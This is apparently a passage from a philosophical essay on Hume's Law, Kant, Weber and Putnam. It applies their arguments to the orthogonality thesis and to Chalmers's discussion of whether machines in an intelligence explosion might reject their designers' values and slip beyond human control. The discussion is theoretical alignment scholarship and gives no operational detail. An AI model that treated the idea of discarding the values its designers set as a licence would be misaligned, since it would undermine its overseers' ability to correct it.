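Pigden replies that Prior's trick has nothing to do with morality. The premise about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, and nobody would conclude that English habits are evidence about hedgehogs. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument, as "hedgehogs" is here, if the argument would still be valid with any other expression of the same grammatical type in its place throughout the conclusion.

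He then proves that if a non-logical expression appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous in the conclusion. The proof relies on the fact that a logically valid argument stays valid whatever its non-logical words mean. Suppose "hedgehog" appears only in the conclusion, and someone uses it to mean "solicitor". The premises keep their meaning because they don't contain the word. If they could now be true while the conclusion was false, the original argument was not valid.

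If "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", no one can deduce a non-vacuous "ought" from premises without one. Replacing "ought to be shot" with "ought to be given medals" would leave Prior's first argument valid, so its conclusion recommends nothing. In his second argument, the either–or sentence is a premise, and replacing "ought to be shot" in the conclusion alone would make the argument invalid, so the argument has a moral premise. Pigden therefore counts the same sentence as moral in the second argument but not in the first.

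Prior had a harder example. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Replacing only one of the two "oughts" makes the argument invalid, so Prior thought the "oughts" were not vacuous. Pigden replaces both at once, and the argument stays valid: if church officers are hedgehogs, and undertakers are church officers, then undertakers are hedgehogs.

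The proof does not cover logical words such as "not" and "all", and some logicians think that "ought" is one of them. They have developed deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and many accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this principle seems to break Hume's Law. If a lifeguard cannot reach a swimmer, it follows that it is false that she ought to reach him. "Ought" is not vacuous here, because the inference fails if "ought" is replaced with "wants".

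Pigden answers that the principle that "ought" implies "can" is not a truth of logic. Martin Luther believed that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary, and also that God forbids some of these acts. He therefore thought that people ought to refrain from things they cannot help doing. Luther may have been badly wrong, but Pigden denies that he contradicted himself. This is plausible, though it requires denying that deontic logic is really logic.

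### Russell's repair

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell proves a version of the law that allows "ought" to be a logical word. She starts from the usual interpretation of deontic logic, in which a moral standard picks out some possible worlds as ideal. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true if all of them are shot in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if, in some situation where it is true, changing only which worlds are ideal could make it false. The sentence about New Zealanders is normative by this test, but "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not, because its truth does not depend on which worlds are ideal. She applies the same test to whole sets of premises.

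According to her theorem, premises that are not normative cannot entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion holds under every choice of ideal worlds whenever the premises are true. The proof starts from a situation in which the premises are true but a different choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false. Because the premises are not normative, they stay true under that different choice. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

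Prior's either–or sentence is normative under Russell's test because, if nobody drank tea, its truth would depend on which worlds are ideal. The first tea argument falls under the exception because, when tea-drinking is common, the either–or sentence is true whatever anyone ought to do. The second is no counterexample because its premises, taken together, are normative. The lifeguard case also falls under the exception, since if she doesn't reach the swimmer in any possible world, she doesn't reach him in any ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal.

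The exception covers every valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. If such premises are true, they stay true whichever worlds count as ideal, and so does any conclusion that validly follows from them. The theorem therefore rules out no valid argument. It is useful because it shows that, given the facts, the conclusions of these arguments hold by every moral standard and so cannot favour one standard over another. A moralist who wants to deduce from human nature that people ought to share their wealth is looking for a conclusion that holds by some standards but not others.

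Russell needed the exception because of an objection to an earlier account. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, tried to treat Hume's Law in the same way as the principle that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that Hume's Law is false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell's later theorem allows this entailment under the exception. Russell also accepts Vranas's complaint that the earlier account counted Prior's either–or sentence as neither descriptive nor normative, and so left open whether it could follow from facts.

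Some philosophers still hope to derive an "ought" that matters. Maitzen wants a derivation that is valid and non-trivial and has true premises. He criticizes Gerhard Schurz's example for assuming that Susan either is already married or should marry, which could be false because Susan may be a toddler or a nun. Maitzen's own derivations use less contentious either–or premises. A critic will ask whether those premises are already normative, and Russell's test is one way to answer. Hilary Putnam would object to the more basic assumption that people can separate factual premises from evaluative ones at all.

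### Searle's promise

Many good arguments are also not valid by logic alone. "Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife" is not valid by its form, because Pigden's example "Obama is a Democrat, so he has no trousers" has the same form, with a true premise and a false conclusion. The argument about Fritz needs the further premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Hume's Law would be much less interesting if a definition could bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" in the same way.

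John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to find such a bridge. He began with an event that anyone could record and ended with an obligation:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised Smith five dollars.
3. By promising, Jones put himself under an obligation to pay Smith.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay Smith.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

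The step from 1 to 2 requires certain conditions. For example, Jones must understand the words and not be saying them in a play. Whether these conditions hold is a question of fact. Searle thinks the step from 2 to 3 is true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. The step from 3 to 4 needs the proviso that other things are equal, since Smith might have released Jones from the promise. Searle moves from 4 to 5 with the same proviso, because someone under an obligation to do something ought to do it.

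Thomson and Thomson (1964), in *How Not to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, questioned the last two steps of Searle's derivation. Jones may have a relative who will starve without the money. To say that other things are equal is partly to say that Jones has no more pressing duty, and that is a moral judgement. Pigden thinks this objection defeats Searle's example but not his method. Searle could move the proviso from his premises to his conclusion. The conclusion would then be that Jones ought to pay *if* nothing cancels or outweighs the promise, which is still a substantial moral claim.

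Hare's objection is more serious. He argued that the step from promising to obligation is a rule of an institution rather than a definition, and that only people who accept the institution have to accept the rule. A chess player whose king is in check ought to get it out of check, but that obligation holds only within the rules of chess. Jones's obligation to pay likewise holds only within the rules of promising. To conclude that he *morally* ought to pay, one must add the premise that people morally ought to follow those rules.

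Pigden defends this objection with the example of William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s. Godwin argued that a person ought to do what is right whether or not he has promised to, and that a promise to do something wrong gives him no reason to do it. Godwin understood what promises were but denied that they create obligations. If Searle's step were true by definition, this denial would be as confused as claiming to have met a married bachelor.

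Searle considers a similar objection about an anthropologist who studies people with an unfamiliar custom of promising. The anthropologist could repeat the derivation while reporting only that Jones did what "they call promising" and that, according to them, he ought to pay. Searle replies that his argument is about the words used literally, as participants can use them. His reply shows that participants draw the conclusion, but not that anyone who understands the practice must join in.

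Duelling makes the point easier to see, because hardly anyone now accepts its rules. When the Duke of Wellington was Prime Minister, the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused him of secretly plotting to bring in Catholicism and refused to apologise, so Wellington challenged him to a duel. The gentlemen's code then obliged Winchelsea to fight or apologise. If Searle's method worked, one could deduce from the challenge alone that Winchelsea ought to have done one or the other. Most people today would say he had no such duty, though they understand what a challenge was.

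Searle answered that no one can be under an obligation without having accepted it, and that Winchelsea had not agreed to be bound. Pigden replies that people have often recognized obligations they never accepted. In the Greek legend, for example, Orestes has a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, who murdered his father. Godwin denied that consent is enough to create an obligation, and Searle's answer would not explain why it is enough, even if he were right that obligation requires consent.

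### From Moore to emotivism

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no definition of "good" in terms of natural facts could succeed. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both words can sensibly ask whether the pleasure a bully takes in his victim's fear is good. Moore thought such a question would remain open whatever natural property replaced pleasure in the definition. He thought goodness was a real, simple property, unlike anything science studies, and that people could know which things had it.

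Ayer agreed with Moore that "good" does not mean "pleasant", since it is not a contradiction to say that some pleasant things are not good. But he rejected Moore's view that "good" names a special property, because no observation could detect one. As a verificationist, Ayer held that a sentence states a fact about the world only if some observation could count for or against it. He concluded that value judgements state no facts, natural or otherwise, and instead express the speaker's feelings, a theory called emotivism. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* paraphrases the emotivist version of "promise-keeping is right" as "Hurrah for promise-keeping!"

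Charles Stevenson developed a subtler emotivism from 1937 onwards. He suggested that "this is good" means roughly "I like this; do so as well". Two neighbours might agree about how much electricity a dam would produce and how many homes it would flood, but still disagree about whether to build it. Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude. On his account, no list of facts entails that the dam is good, because calling it good is partly an attempt to get others to favour it.

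Emotivism would explain Hume's Law, but Pigden denies that the law is evidence for emotivism. Verificationists thought that statements about ordinary things followed from statements about observations, so that a suitable set of sensations would entail, for example, that a hedgehog was present. If moral judgements were the only statements that did not follow from observations, they would seem to be a different kind of speech. Philippa Foot also accepted a loose form of verificationism, so to avoid emotivism she argued that moral judgements do follow from facts. Without verificationism, statements about hedgehogs are as hard to deduce from observations as moral judgements are, and the gap between "is" and "ought" needs no special explanation.

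Pigden (2025) draws the same lesson from Russell's proofs in his review of her book *Barriers to Entailment*. Russell shows that no general claim follows from particular ones for much the same reason that no "ought" follows from an "is". For example, Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all the Cambridge spies did, and Anthony Blunt stayed in Britain. Nobody infers from this that "all the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" merely expresses a feeling. An emotivist therefore needs an argument beyond the gap between "is" and "ought", such as one from the claim about motivation.

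The standard reply to Moore is that two concepts can refer to the same property. People understood the word "water" long before anyone knew about hydrogen, so they could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O. The question was open even though water was H₂O. Goodness might likewise be the same property as, say, whatever makes lives go well, even though "good" does not mean that. Moore's argument is about the meanings of words, so it cannot rule this out.

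The reply neither shows that goodness *is* a natural property nor refutes Hume's Law. Deducing "there is water in the glass" from "there is H₂O in the glass" requires the premise that water is H₂O. A philosopher who identifies goodness with what makes lives go well needs a similar premise, which already contains the word "good". This is why *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* treats the logical question as the wrong one for metaethics. On that view, the important question is whether facts about what is right hold entirely because of other facts, and studying what sentences entail cannot answer it.

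### From the gap to separability

Yudkowsky calls the principle behind the orthogonality thesis "Hume's Guillotine", another name for Hume's Law. He explains the gap by saying that an "ought" sentence invokes a ranking. "It's better to go outside than to stay inside" ranks going outside above staying inside, whereas "the sun is shining" ranks nothing. Premises that mention no ranking do not entail that one option is better. Prior's trick produces exceptions here too, since "the sun is shining" entails "either the sun is shining or it's better to go outside", but they are as useless as the one about tea.

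One could argue from the gap to separability in two steps, both faulty. The first is that because no "ought" follows from the facts, a machine could know all the facts without concluding that it ought to stop making paperclips. The second is that it could therefore know all the facts and want anything.

The first argument, from Hume's Law, overlooks ways of reaching a conclusion other than deduction. Facts about the past don't entail any claim about tomorrow either, so a machine that knew the whole history of the world could expect kettles to freeze water tomorrow without contradicting itself. It would still be a poor planner, because intelligent agents also learn from experience. If there are moral truths, an intelligent machine might learn them without deducing them from other facts. Bostrom can still reply that an agent might plan well without forming true moral beliefs, but that reply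 depends on what planning requires, not on Hume's Law.

The second step treats a desire as if it were a conclusion. Hume's Law is about which statements follow from which, and a desire for paperclips is not a statement. A machine might want to make paperclips without believing that it ought to, or believe that it ought to stop without wanting to. It might also lose interest in paperclips after learning about the people it harmed, without inferring anything about what it ought to do.

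The missing premise is that no knowledge, whether of ordinary facts or of what is right, guarantees any particular final goal in every agent that has it. The moral part of this premise contradicts what Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that knowing what is right must, by definition, motivate any being. He says he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments for orthogonality who still defends this view. But universalist moral internalism is consistent with Hume's Law. A follower of Cudworth could hold that no "ought" follows from an "is", that every sufficiently intelligent being perceives moral truths directly, and that this perception moves them all to act. Kant also accepts the gap while holding that reason condemns some ends.

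Even with the missing premise, the argument would show only that knowledge does not fix an agent's goals. To show that almost any goal is compatible with great intelligence, one must also assume that nothing else about being intelligent, such as the way the agent had to learn, restricts its goals. The claim about motivation supports part of what is needed, because it implies that a belief cannot produce a desire by itself. The gap between "is" and "ought" supports neither the missing premise nor the additional assumption. It shows only that a machine could accept all the ordinary facts and reject morality without contradicting itself.

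Separability could be true even if there were no gap between "is" and "ought". If Searle was right, a machine that had promised to pay Smith five dollars could correctly deduce that it ought to pay him. But the machine could still spend the money on wire for more paperclips, unless believing that it ought to pay had to motivate it to do so.

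## Kant's separation of "is" from "ought", and why it does not make ends arbitrary

Kant agreed with Hume that nobody can work out what ought to happen merely from what does happen. But he thought that "ought" comes from reason itself, and that reason therefore requires some ultimate ends and forbids others. The vocabulary of facts and values that some writers credit to him came a century later. Its best-known user, the sociologist Max Weber, did not share Kant's confidence that reason can judge ends.

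### Theoretical and practical reason

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant describes two ways reason can know an object. In theoretical knowledge, the object comes from elsewhere and reason works out what it is like. In practical knowledge, reason makes the object real. A surveyor who measures a bridge has theoretical knowledge of it. A woman who realizes that she must return her neighbour's ladder has practical knowledge, and its object, the ladder's return, will not exist until she brings it about. This resembles the contrast between the detective's record and the shopping list, but Smith puts only desires and similar attitudes on the side of the list, whereas Kant thinks some knowledge belongs there too.

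Later in the book, at A547/B575 (the page numbers of the first two editions), Kant applies this contrast to the word "ought". People who study nature can find out what is, was or will be the case, but Kant thinks "ought" has no meaning in that study. He compares asking what ought to happen in nature to asking what properties a circle ought to have. A geologist can explain why a hillside slid onto a road, but it would make no sense for her to add that it ought not to have slid.

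Human actions have natural causes too. Kant's example is a man who tells a malicious lie and causes trouble for other people. One can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a shameless temperament. People blame the man anyway, because they think he ought to have told the truth whatever had shaped him. Kant infers that natural causes, however many there are, can make someone want to do something but can never make it true that he ought to.

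Hume could not see how an "ought" could be deduced from statements that contained none. Kant objects to deriving a moral "ought" from experience, because it applies whether or not people do what it requires, and observation shows only what they do. If a survey found that every borrower in a town lied to the bank, that would be no evidence that borrowers ought to lie. Facts still matter, because Kant accepts that "ought" implies "can". Someone cannot have a duty to return a borrowed ladder if it has burned to ashes. According to *The Freedom to Design Nature*, the inference from "ought" to "can" has to bridge natural possibility and moral necessity.

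Kant's account of how "ought" can apply to actions that have natural causes is more controversial. He sets out one proof that some causes must start a series of events by themselves, and another that everything happens according to the laws of nature. He reconciles the two by saying that the laws of nature govern the world as it appears to us, while the liar as he is in himself may still be free. A reader can reject this theory and still accept the separation of "is" from "ought", since the examples of the landslide and the survey do not depend on it.

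### How people came to speak of facts and values

Kant wrote about "is" and "ought", theoretical and practical reason, and the moral worth of actions, but he did not divide everything into a realm of facts and a realm of values. German philosophers made that division common in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Hermann Lotze (1817–1881) prepared the way by distinguishing what exists from what is valid. Lotze would say that a planet exists, while Pythagoras's theorem, which has no place or date, holds. He thought about values in a similar way. His doctoral student Wilhelm Windelband belonged to the neo-Kantians, a movement that revived Kant's philosophy from the 1860s. Windelband separated judgements such as "this thing is white" from evaluations such as "this thing is good". Psychologists can explain why people make these evaluations, but Windelband thought that philosophers had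 the further task of asking which ones are valid for everyone.

Windelband's student Heinrich Rickert applied the distinction to the writing of history. A historian cannot record everything, so she uses values to decide what is important. She may write about the French Revolution because it affected things people care about, such as liberty and property. Rickert argued that she can do this without judging whether the Revolution did more good than harm.

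Neither Windelband nor Rickert thought that values were arbitrary. They separated values from facts partly to keep psychologists from treating values as facts about what people happen to like. Weber, who knew Rickert well, adopted his distinction but did not share his hope that philosophers could establish which values are valid for everyone.

Weber developed his view during a quarrel among German economists and sociologists in the years before the First World War. He and Werner Sombart objected to professors who preached political ideals in their lectures, while Gustav Schmoller took the other side. Weber had explained in a 1904 essay that a person with an end in view can use science to learn whether his means will work, what side effects they will have, and whether his ends are consistent with one another.

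Suppose a minister wants to save small farms by taxing imported grain. An economist can estimate how many farms the tax would save and how much it would add to the price of bread. She can also point out that the minister has promised cheap food. But she cannot show, as an economist, whether small farms matter more than cheap bread. Weber thought that no scientific procedure, whether empirical or purely rational, could settle a conflict between ultimate values, and that each person has to choose.

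The neo-Kantians also had a link to the logical positivists, who shared Ayer's verificationism. Rickert supervised the doctorate of Bruno Bauch, who supervised that of Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) describes a Kantian influence on the positivists "with a Humean twist". Many Kantians, he says, take Kant to mean that "murder is wrong" is a way of saying "do not murder" and so describes no fact. On this reading, Kant agrees with Hume that the judgement states no fact but disagrees that it expresses a feeling, because he thinks reason can justify it. The positivists had lost faith in Kant's idea of pure practical reason. Some of them still treated moral judgements as disguised commands, but they thought that nothing could justify these commands and that they merely reflected what the speaker wanted.

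Putnam attributes the first idea only to Kant "so interpreted", and the interpretation needs a qualification. Kant thought that moral principles take the form of commands only for beings who might disobey them. A perfectly good being would act on the same principles without needing any "ought", just as a man who loves walking doesn't need his doctor to order him to walk. The command therefore depends on a principle that Kant considers correct for every rational being, and the positivists had no replacement for that principle.

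### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

In *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), better known in English as the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguishes two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative states what people should do given an end they have, while a categorical imperative applies to them whatever their ends.

Some hypothetical imperatives are rules of skill, and Kant's example of these would suit Bostrom well. Kant says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing someone are equally good if they work, and that as far as skill is concerned it does not matter whether the end is reasonable. He adds that parents have their children learn many skills because they cannot know which ends the children will later adopt.

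Kant thinks reason requires a person to take any necessary means to his end that is in his power, or else give up the end. The man who wants to catch the 8:10 train but stays on the sofa violates this requirement, though on the sceptical reading of Hume he violates no requirement of reason.

Other hypothetical imperatives are rules of prudence, which tell people how to be happy. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant says that in matters of prudence reason is only "a handmaid to natural inclination". This is close to Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions. Kant thinks the image fits prudence but leaves out reason's most important function, which is to issue a categorical imperative.

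The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* gives two versions of the categorical imperative: always respect the humanity in others, and act only on rules that could hold for everyone. Kant regards both as statements of one principle.

### The false promise

Kant asks whether a person's maxim, the rule the person is actually following, could hold for everyone. In his example, a man needs money that he knows he will never be able to repay. He considers acting on the maxim that whenever he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to repay it, even though he knows he won't.

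The man must now imagine a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim as if by a law of nature. Lenders in that world would know that such promises are worthless and would laugh at them, so he could not get his loan. His plan works only because other people do not act on the same maxim. He therefore cannot consistently want both to get money by this promise and to have everyone act as he does.

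The maxim fails the test because the man's own purpose conflicts with the rule he would have to want everyone to follow. It fails even if he knows that nobody will ever find him out, because Kant is not predicting that one lie will destroy the trust between lenders and borrowers. Nor does Kant start from the premise that a world without trust would be a bad place to live.

The test has well-known difficulties. The man might describe his maxim so narrowly that it applies only to borrowers with his name on Tuesdays. Everyone could follow that maxim without making lenders suspicious. Kantians answer that this is not his real maxim, since he would take the money just as readily on another day. The test also seems to rule out some innocent plans. If everyone followed a woman's plan to buy second-hand books and never sell any, there would be no second-hand books to buy. A defender of Kant could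 say that she does not care whether she ever sells a book, and that her real maxim is to buy books she likes and keep them as long as she likes them. But if Kantians may redescribe a maxim whenever the test gives the wrong answer, their moral judgement decides the case rather than the test.

The test also allows more ends than one might expect. Everyone could follow the maxim of the man who collects bus timetables honestly in his spare time. Kant says that natural inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to get rid of them would be harmful and blameworthy. He objects when someone makes an inclination the unconditional rule of his life, so that he would do anything to satisfy it. The collector is therefore free to want timetables for their own sake, as long as he doesn't put them above everything else. Similarly, a Kantian would object to someone making paperclips only if that person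 would do anything to make them.

### Humanity as an end

So far the test only forbids certain ways of pursuing ends. Kant also thinks reason supplies ends of its own. He tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means roughly the capacity to set ends and to reason about them. A passenger may use a bus driver as a means, provided the passenger also treats the driver as a being with ends of his own. The false promise fails this requirement because the lender cannot agree to a plan that depends on deceiving him about it.

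Kant starts from the claim that each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself because he is a rational being. Every other rational being does so for the same reason, and Kant concludes that rational nature is an end for everyone. A critic can grant that each person must value his own rational nature and still ask why he must value anyone else's. Two people may both want the last seat on a train because they are tired, and neither has to want the other to get it. Gewirth and Korsgaard have each tried to supply the missing step.

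In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, Kant defines an objective end as one that people ought to have and that reason alone sets for them. He contrasts it with happiness, which everyone wants by nature, so he thinks it would be absurd to say that they *ought* to want it. But he thinks everyone ought to aim at the highest good, a world in which people are virtuous and as happy as their virtue deserves. This end comes from morality and is not its basis. For example, a witness in court can know that she should tell the truth without first finding a purpose that it would serve.

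### Respect as a motive

Kant holds that people need no further desire in order to care that reason forbids an end, because awareness of the moral law is an incentive by itself. He calls the resulting motive respect. A Humean may say that respect is just another desire. Kant can agree that it is a feeling, but he thinks that awareness of the law produces it without help from any earlier desire, which the claim about motivation rules out. Nagel's account of motivated desires has the same structure.

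Kant also disagrees with Hume about how ordinary desires lead to action. For Hume, the strongest passion decides what a person does. Kant says that an incentive can move a free person only if he has adopted it into a maxim. On this view, the student who stays in to revise has made it her rule to put her work first, and has not simply felt a calm passion outweigh her wish to go dancing. If she had gone dancing, she would also have been following a rule.

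### The "fact of reason"

Kant still has to show that the moral law applies to people. In the last part of the *Groundwork* he argued from freedom to the law. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he instead calls awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which he thinks people cannot derive from anything they knew before. The name is confusing in a discussion of facts and values, because Kant thinks this awareness is already awareness of an "ought". He therefore does not break Hume's Law when he draws conclusions about duty from it.

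Kant now argues in the opposite direction, from the law to freedom. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, he asks the reader to imagine that Phalaris, an ancient tyrant who roasted his enemies in a bronze bull, orders someone to commit perjury and has the bull brought in. Nobody can be certain that he would refuse. But Kant says that anyone in this position knows that he ought to refuse, and rightly concludes that he could. Only in this way, he thinks, do people learn that they are free. (Luther, who believed that people have duties they cannot fulfil, would have rejected the inference from "ought" to "can".)

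The example makes it plausible that people recognize a demand that does not depend on what they want, since someone facing the bull wants very badly to live. It does not show that the demand comes from reason. Hume would say it comes from a calm passion, such as a love of honesty. A psychologist might say that the person's parents taught him to feel this way. Kant gives no argument that would convince someone who examines himself and finds only such feelings. His case against the claim about ends is therefore incomplete, though Hume's case for it also depended on an account of reason that Kant did not share.

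### The rational being without a moral law

In the same book, Kant divides human nature into three predispositions. First, people have drives, such as hunger and the urge to reproduce, that need no reason. Second, they compare themselves with others and use reason to get what they want. Third, they have a capacity to respect the moral law, which Kant calls the predisposition to personality. In a footnote (6:26 in the standard German edition), he explains why he does not treat this third capacity as part of being rational. Being excellent at planning is not enough to discover the moral law, so people cannot derive that law from the rules of good planning.

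Kant writes that "the most rational mortal being in the world" might still need incentives that come from objects of desire. It could reason perfectly well about how to satisfy its desires as fully as possible "without ever suspecting the possibility" of a moral law that commands absolutely. Kant adds that if people did not have this law within them, no amount of clever reasoning would let them produce it or persuade their wills to follow it.

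Kant concedes a lot to the separability claim here. His being has everything Bostrom calls intelligence, and its lack of morality involves no mistake in reasoning. Kant also puts no limit on what it might desire. It could want power or comfort, and the footnote does not rule out a desire to make paperclips.

However, Kant qualifies his remark with "at least, not so far as we can see". He may mean only that nobody can infer from a being's rationality that it knows the moral law, which would leave open whether any being could reason so well and know nothing of morality. Hume's argument about knowing virtue and conforming the will to it had a similar limit, though it concerned whether moral knowledge would move every mind, while Kant's remark concerns whether every skilled reasoner would have that knowledge.

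The footnote also does not commit Kant to the claim about ends. Human beings have the moral law within them, so for them a life that puts desire above morality is still contrary to reason. The being in the footnote escapes this criticism only because it has no access to the standard. Similarly, if a colour-blind person cannot sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, that does not show that red and green are the same.

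The footnote is in some tension with the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that the moral law holds for all rational beings. The most likely explanation is that he uses "rational" in two senses. In the *Groundwork* he means beings whose reason can move them to act by itself, while in the footnote he allows that a being could be rational only in the sense of reasoning well about its desires. Only the second sense matches Bostrom's "intelligence".

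Kant describes another way great skill can go with bad ends. A person can know the moral law, feel its force, and still put self-love first. Kant calls this reversing the proper order of one's incentives, and he finds a tendency to it even in the best people. But he denies that anyone can completely get rid of the capacity to respect the moral law. He would therefore deny that Dung's unmoved ethics expert is really aware of that law. He can accept an agent that is aware of the law and overrides it, or one that has never suspected the law exists.

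### Chalmers on Hume, Kant and intelligent machines

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asks what the dispute between Hume and Kant implies for an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. As Chalmers describes the dispute, on Hume's view a system can have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it is, while on Kant's view some values are more rational than others. If rationality constrains values, and intelligence is closely enough tied to rationality, then intelligence constrains values too.

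A later machine might then reject the values of the machines that designed it because it finds them irrational. Chalmers thinks this would make the values of later machines harder for people to control, but that those values might also be better. Kant thought a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence goes together with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

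How closely two things must go together for this to work is partly a mathematical question. Suppose one could score many machines for intelligence, rationality and morality. A correlation of 1 between two scores means that they rise in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight-line trend in one tells you nothing about the other. If the correlation between intelligence and rationality is *a*, and the correlation between rationality and morality is *b*, then the correlation between intelligence and morality can be as low as

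*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the formula gives 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the more intelligent machines might be no more moral than the others. If both are 0.9, it gives 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so intelligence and morality must be fairly strongly correlated. If rationality and morality are perfectly correlated, as a strict Kantian might expect, *b* is 1 and the formula gives *a*, so intelligence is as closely correlated with morality as it is with rationality.

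Chalmers mentions two reasons why the link between intelligence and morality might fail. Intelligence and rationality might be separable, or Kant might be using "rationality" in a special sense that already includes morality. The footnote in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* supports the second reason, since Kant's excellent planner lacks the part of reason that would make it moral. Kant therefore gives less support than he first appears to give to the view that very intelligent machines will become good. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and morality would leave room for exceptions, and the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such exceptions are possible.

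Chalmers leans towards Hume's view. He notes that discussions of AI usually assume a design in which goals are independent of reasoning about facts and means. He accepts that engineers could build such systems, at least limited ones, but he does not find it obvious that all AI systems will work this way, that human beings work this way, or that this is a good way to build AI.

### What the Kantian distinction can support

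Someone who appeals to "the Kantian distinction" between facts and values may mean Kant's view or Weber's. The two views differ on the four claims as follows.

| Claim | Kant | Weber |
|---|---|---|
| About motivation | Rejects it | Takes no clear position |
| About ends | Rejects it | Comes close to accepting it |
| About inference | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| About content | Takes no clear position | Relies on something like it |

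Kant's distinction supports only the claim that "ought" cannot be inferred from "is". To argue from it that ultimate ends are arbitrary, one must also assume that only facts could justify an end, which Kant would deny.

Weber's position is closer to the claim about ends, though he holds that reason can detect when a person's ends conflict. To reach it, he needs both the gap between "is" and "ought" and the view that nothing outside the empirical sciences can settle which ultimate ends are right. The gap alone is not enough, since Windelband and Rickert also accepted it and believed that some values are valid for everyone. Even with both premises, Weber shows only that nobody can prove an ultimate end right or wrong. His work does not address the separate question of whether an extremely intelligent being could have making paperclips as its ultimate end.

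Weber relies on the claim about content because he asks scholars to report facts and keep their opinions of them out of their lectures. A sociologist can easily do this when she reports that a landlord raised his tenants' rent by a third, but it is harder when the most accurate word for his conduct is "greedy" or "cruel". She can then follow Weber's rule only if she can state what the word describes without also condemning the landlord.

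## Whether facts and values can be pulled apart

Putnam argued that scholars often cannot follow Weber's rule, because evaluative judgements do not always divide into description and evaluation as the claim about content requires. He accepted distinguishing facts from values where that is useful, but objected to turning the distinction into a dichotomy that sorts every possible judgement into one class or the other.

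### From a distinction to a dichotomy

Putnam thinks ordinary distinctions all have limits, and nobody is surprised when they sometimes fail to apply. People can tell day from night, for example, without supposing that dusk must be one or the other. The logical positivists wanted a division that covered every judgement. They held that each one was a statement of fact, a truth that follows from the meanings of words, or nonsense, and they counted ethics as nonsense.

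This scheme relied on a second dichotomy, between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic statement, such as "robins have feathers", also depends on what the world is like. Since "cruelty is wrong" is not true by definition and fails Ayer's test of observation, it belonged to neither class.

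W. V. Quine attacked the line between analytic and synthetic statements in 1951. Physicists, for example, accept conservation of energy partly because it fits their experiments and partly because it makes their theories more elegant. The positivists had to say whether the principle was a fact or a convention, and Quine thought the question was hopeless. He described science as a grey cloth, black with fact and white with convention, and said he could find no thread that was wholly one or the other. Putnam thinks Quine went too far, since "all bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition, but he agrees that much of science belongs in neither class. The economist Vivian Walsh added that if the positivists could not separate fact from convention, they could not rule out that the cloth was also red with values.

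The positivists also had to change their idea of a fact. For Hume, a fact was roughly something people could have a sense impression of, and he found no such impression of wrongness. But nobody has a sense impression of an electron either. In 1938 Carnap decided that scientists could use words like "electron" as long as the whole theory helped them predict what they would observe. Putnam argues that this removed the original reason for denying that ethics deals with facts. A positivist could answer that electrons help with predictions and wrongness does not, but that is a new argument that needs its own defence. Putnam's history shows that the positivists had bad reasons for separating facts from values, but he needs examples to show that the two are hard to separate.

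### Values in the choice of theories

Some of Putnam's examples come from science. Suppose two theories fit every observation of a planet so far, but according to one the planet will stay in its present orbit, and according to the other it will stop next Tuesday. An astronomer rejects the second theory because it is needlessly complicated and clashes with the rest of physics. When she calls a theory simple, coherent or plausible, she is judging what people ought to believe, and Putnam calls the standards she uses epistemic values.

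From the early 1950s Carnap tried to replace such judgements with a mechanical procedure for choosing between hypotheses, but Putnam says the attempt failed. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI does follow a fixed formula, but the formula gives extra weight to simple programs, which is itself a preference for simplicity.

One might defend this preference on the grounds that simple theories have usually turned out to be true. Roderick Firth objected that people can tell which theories turned out to be true only by relying on simplicity, coherence and the like. Putnam accepts that the defence is circular but still finds it good enough. He concludes that our inability to justify ethical values from outside does not make them worse off than epistemic values such as simplicity.

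He also grants that the two kinds of value serve different concerns, which limits the argument's force against the separability claim. A machine must prefer simple theories in order to forecast well, but that preference affects its predictions and need not affect its goals. The two programs that could control the reservoir might share every epistemic value and still make opposite choices about the village.

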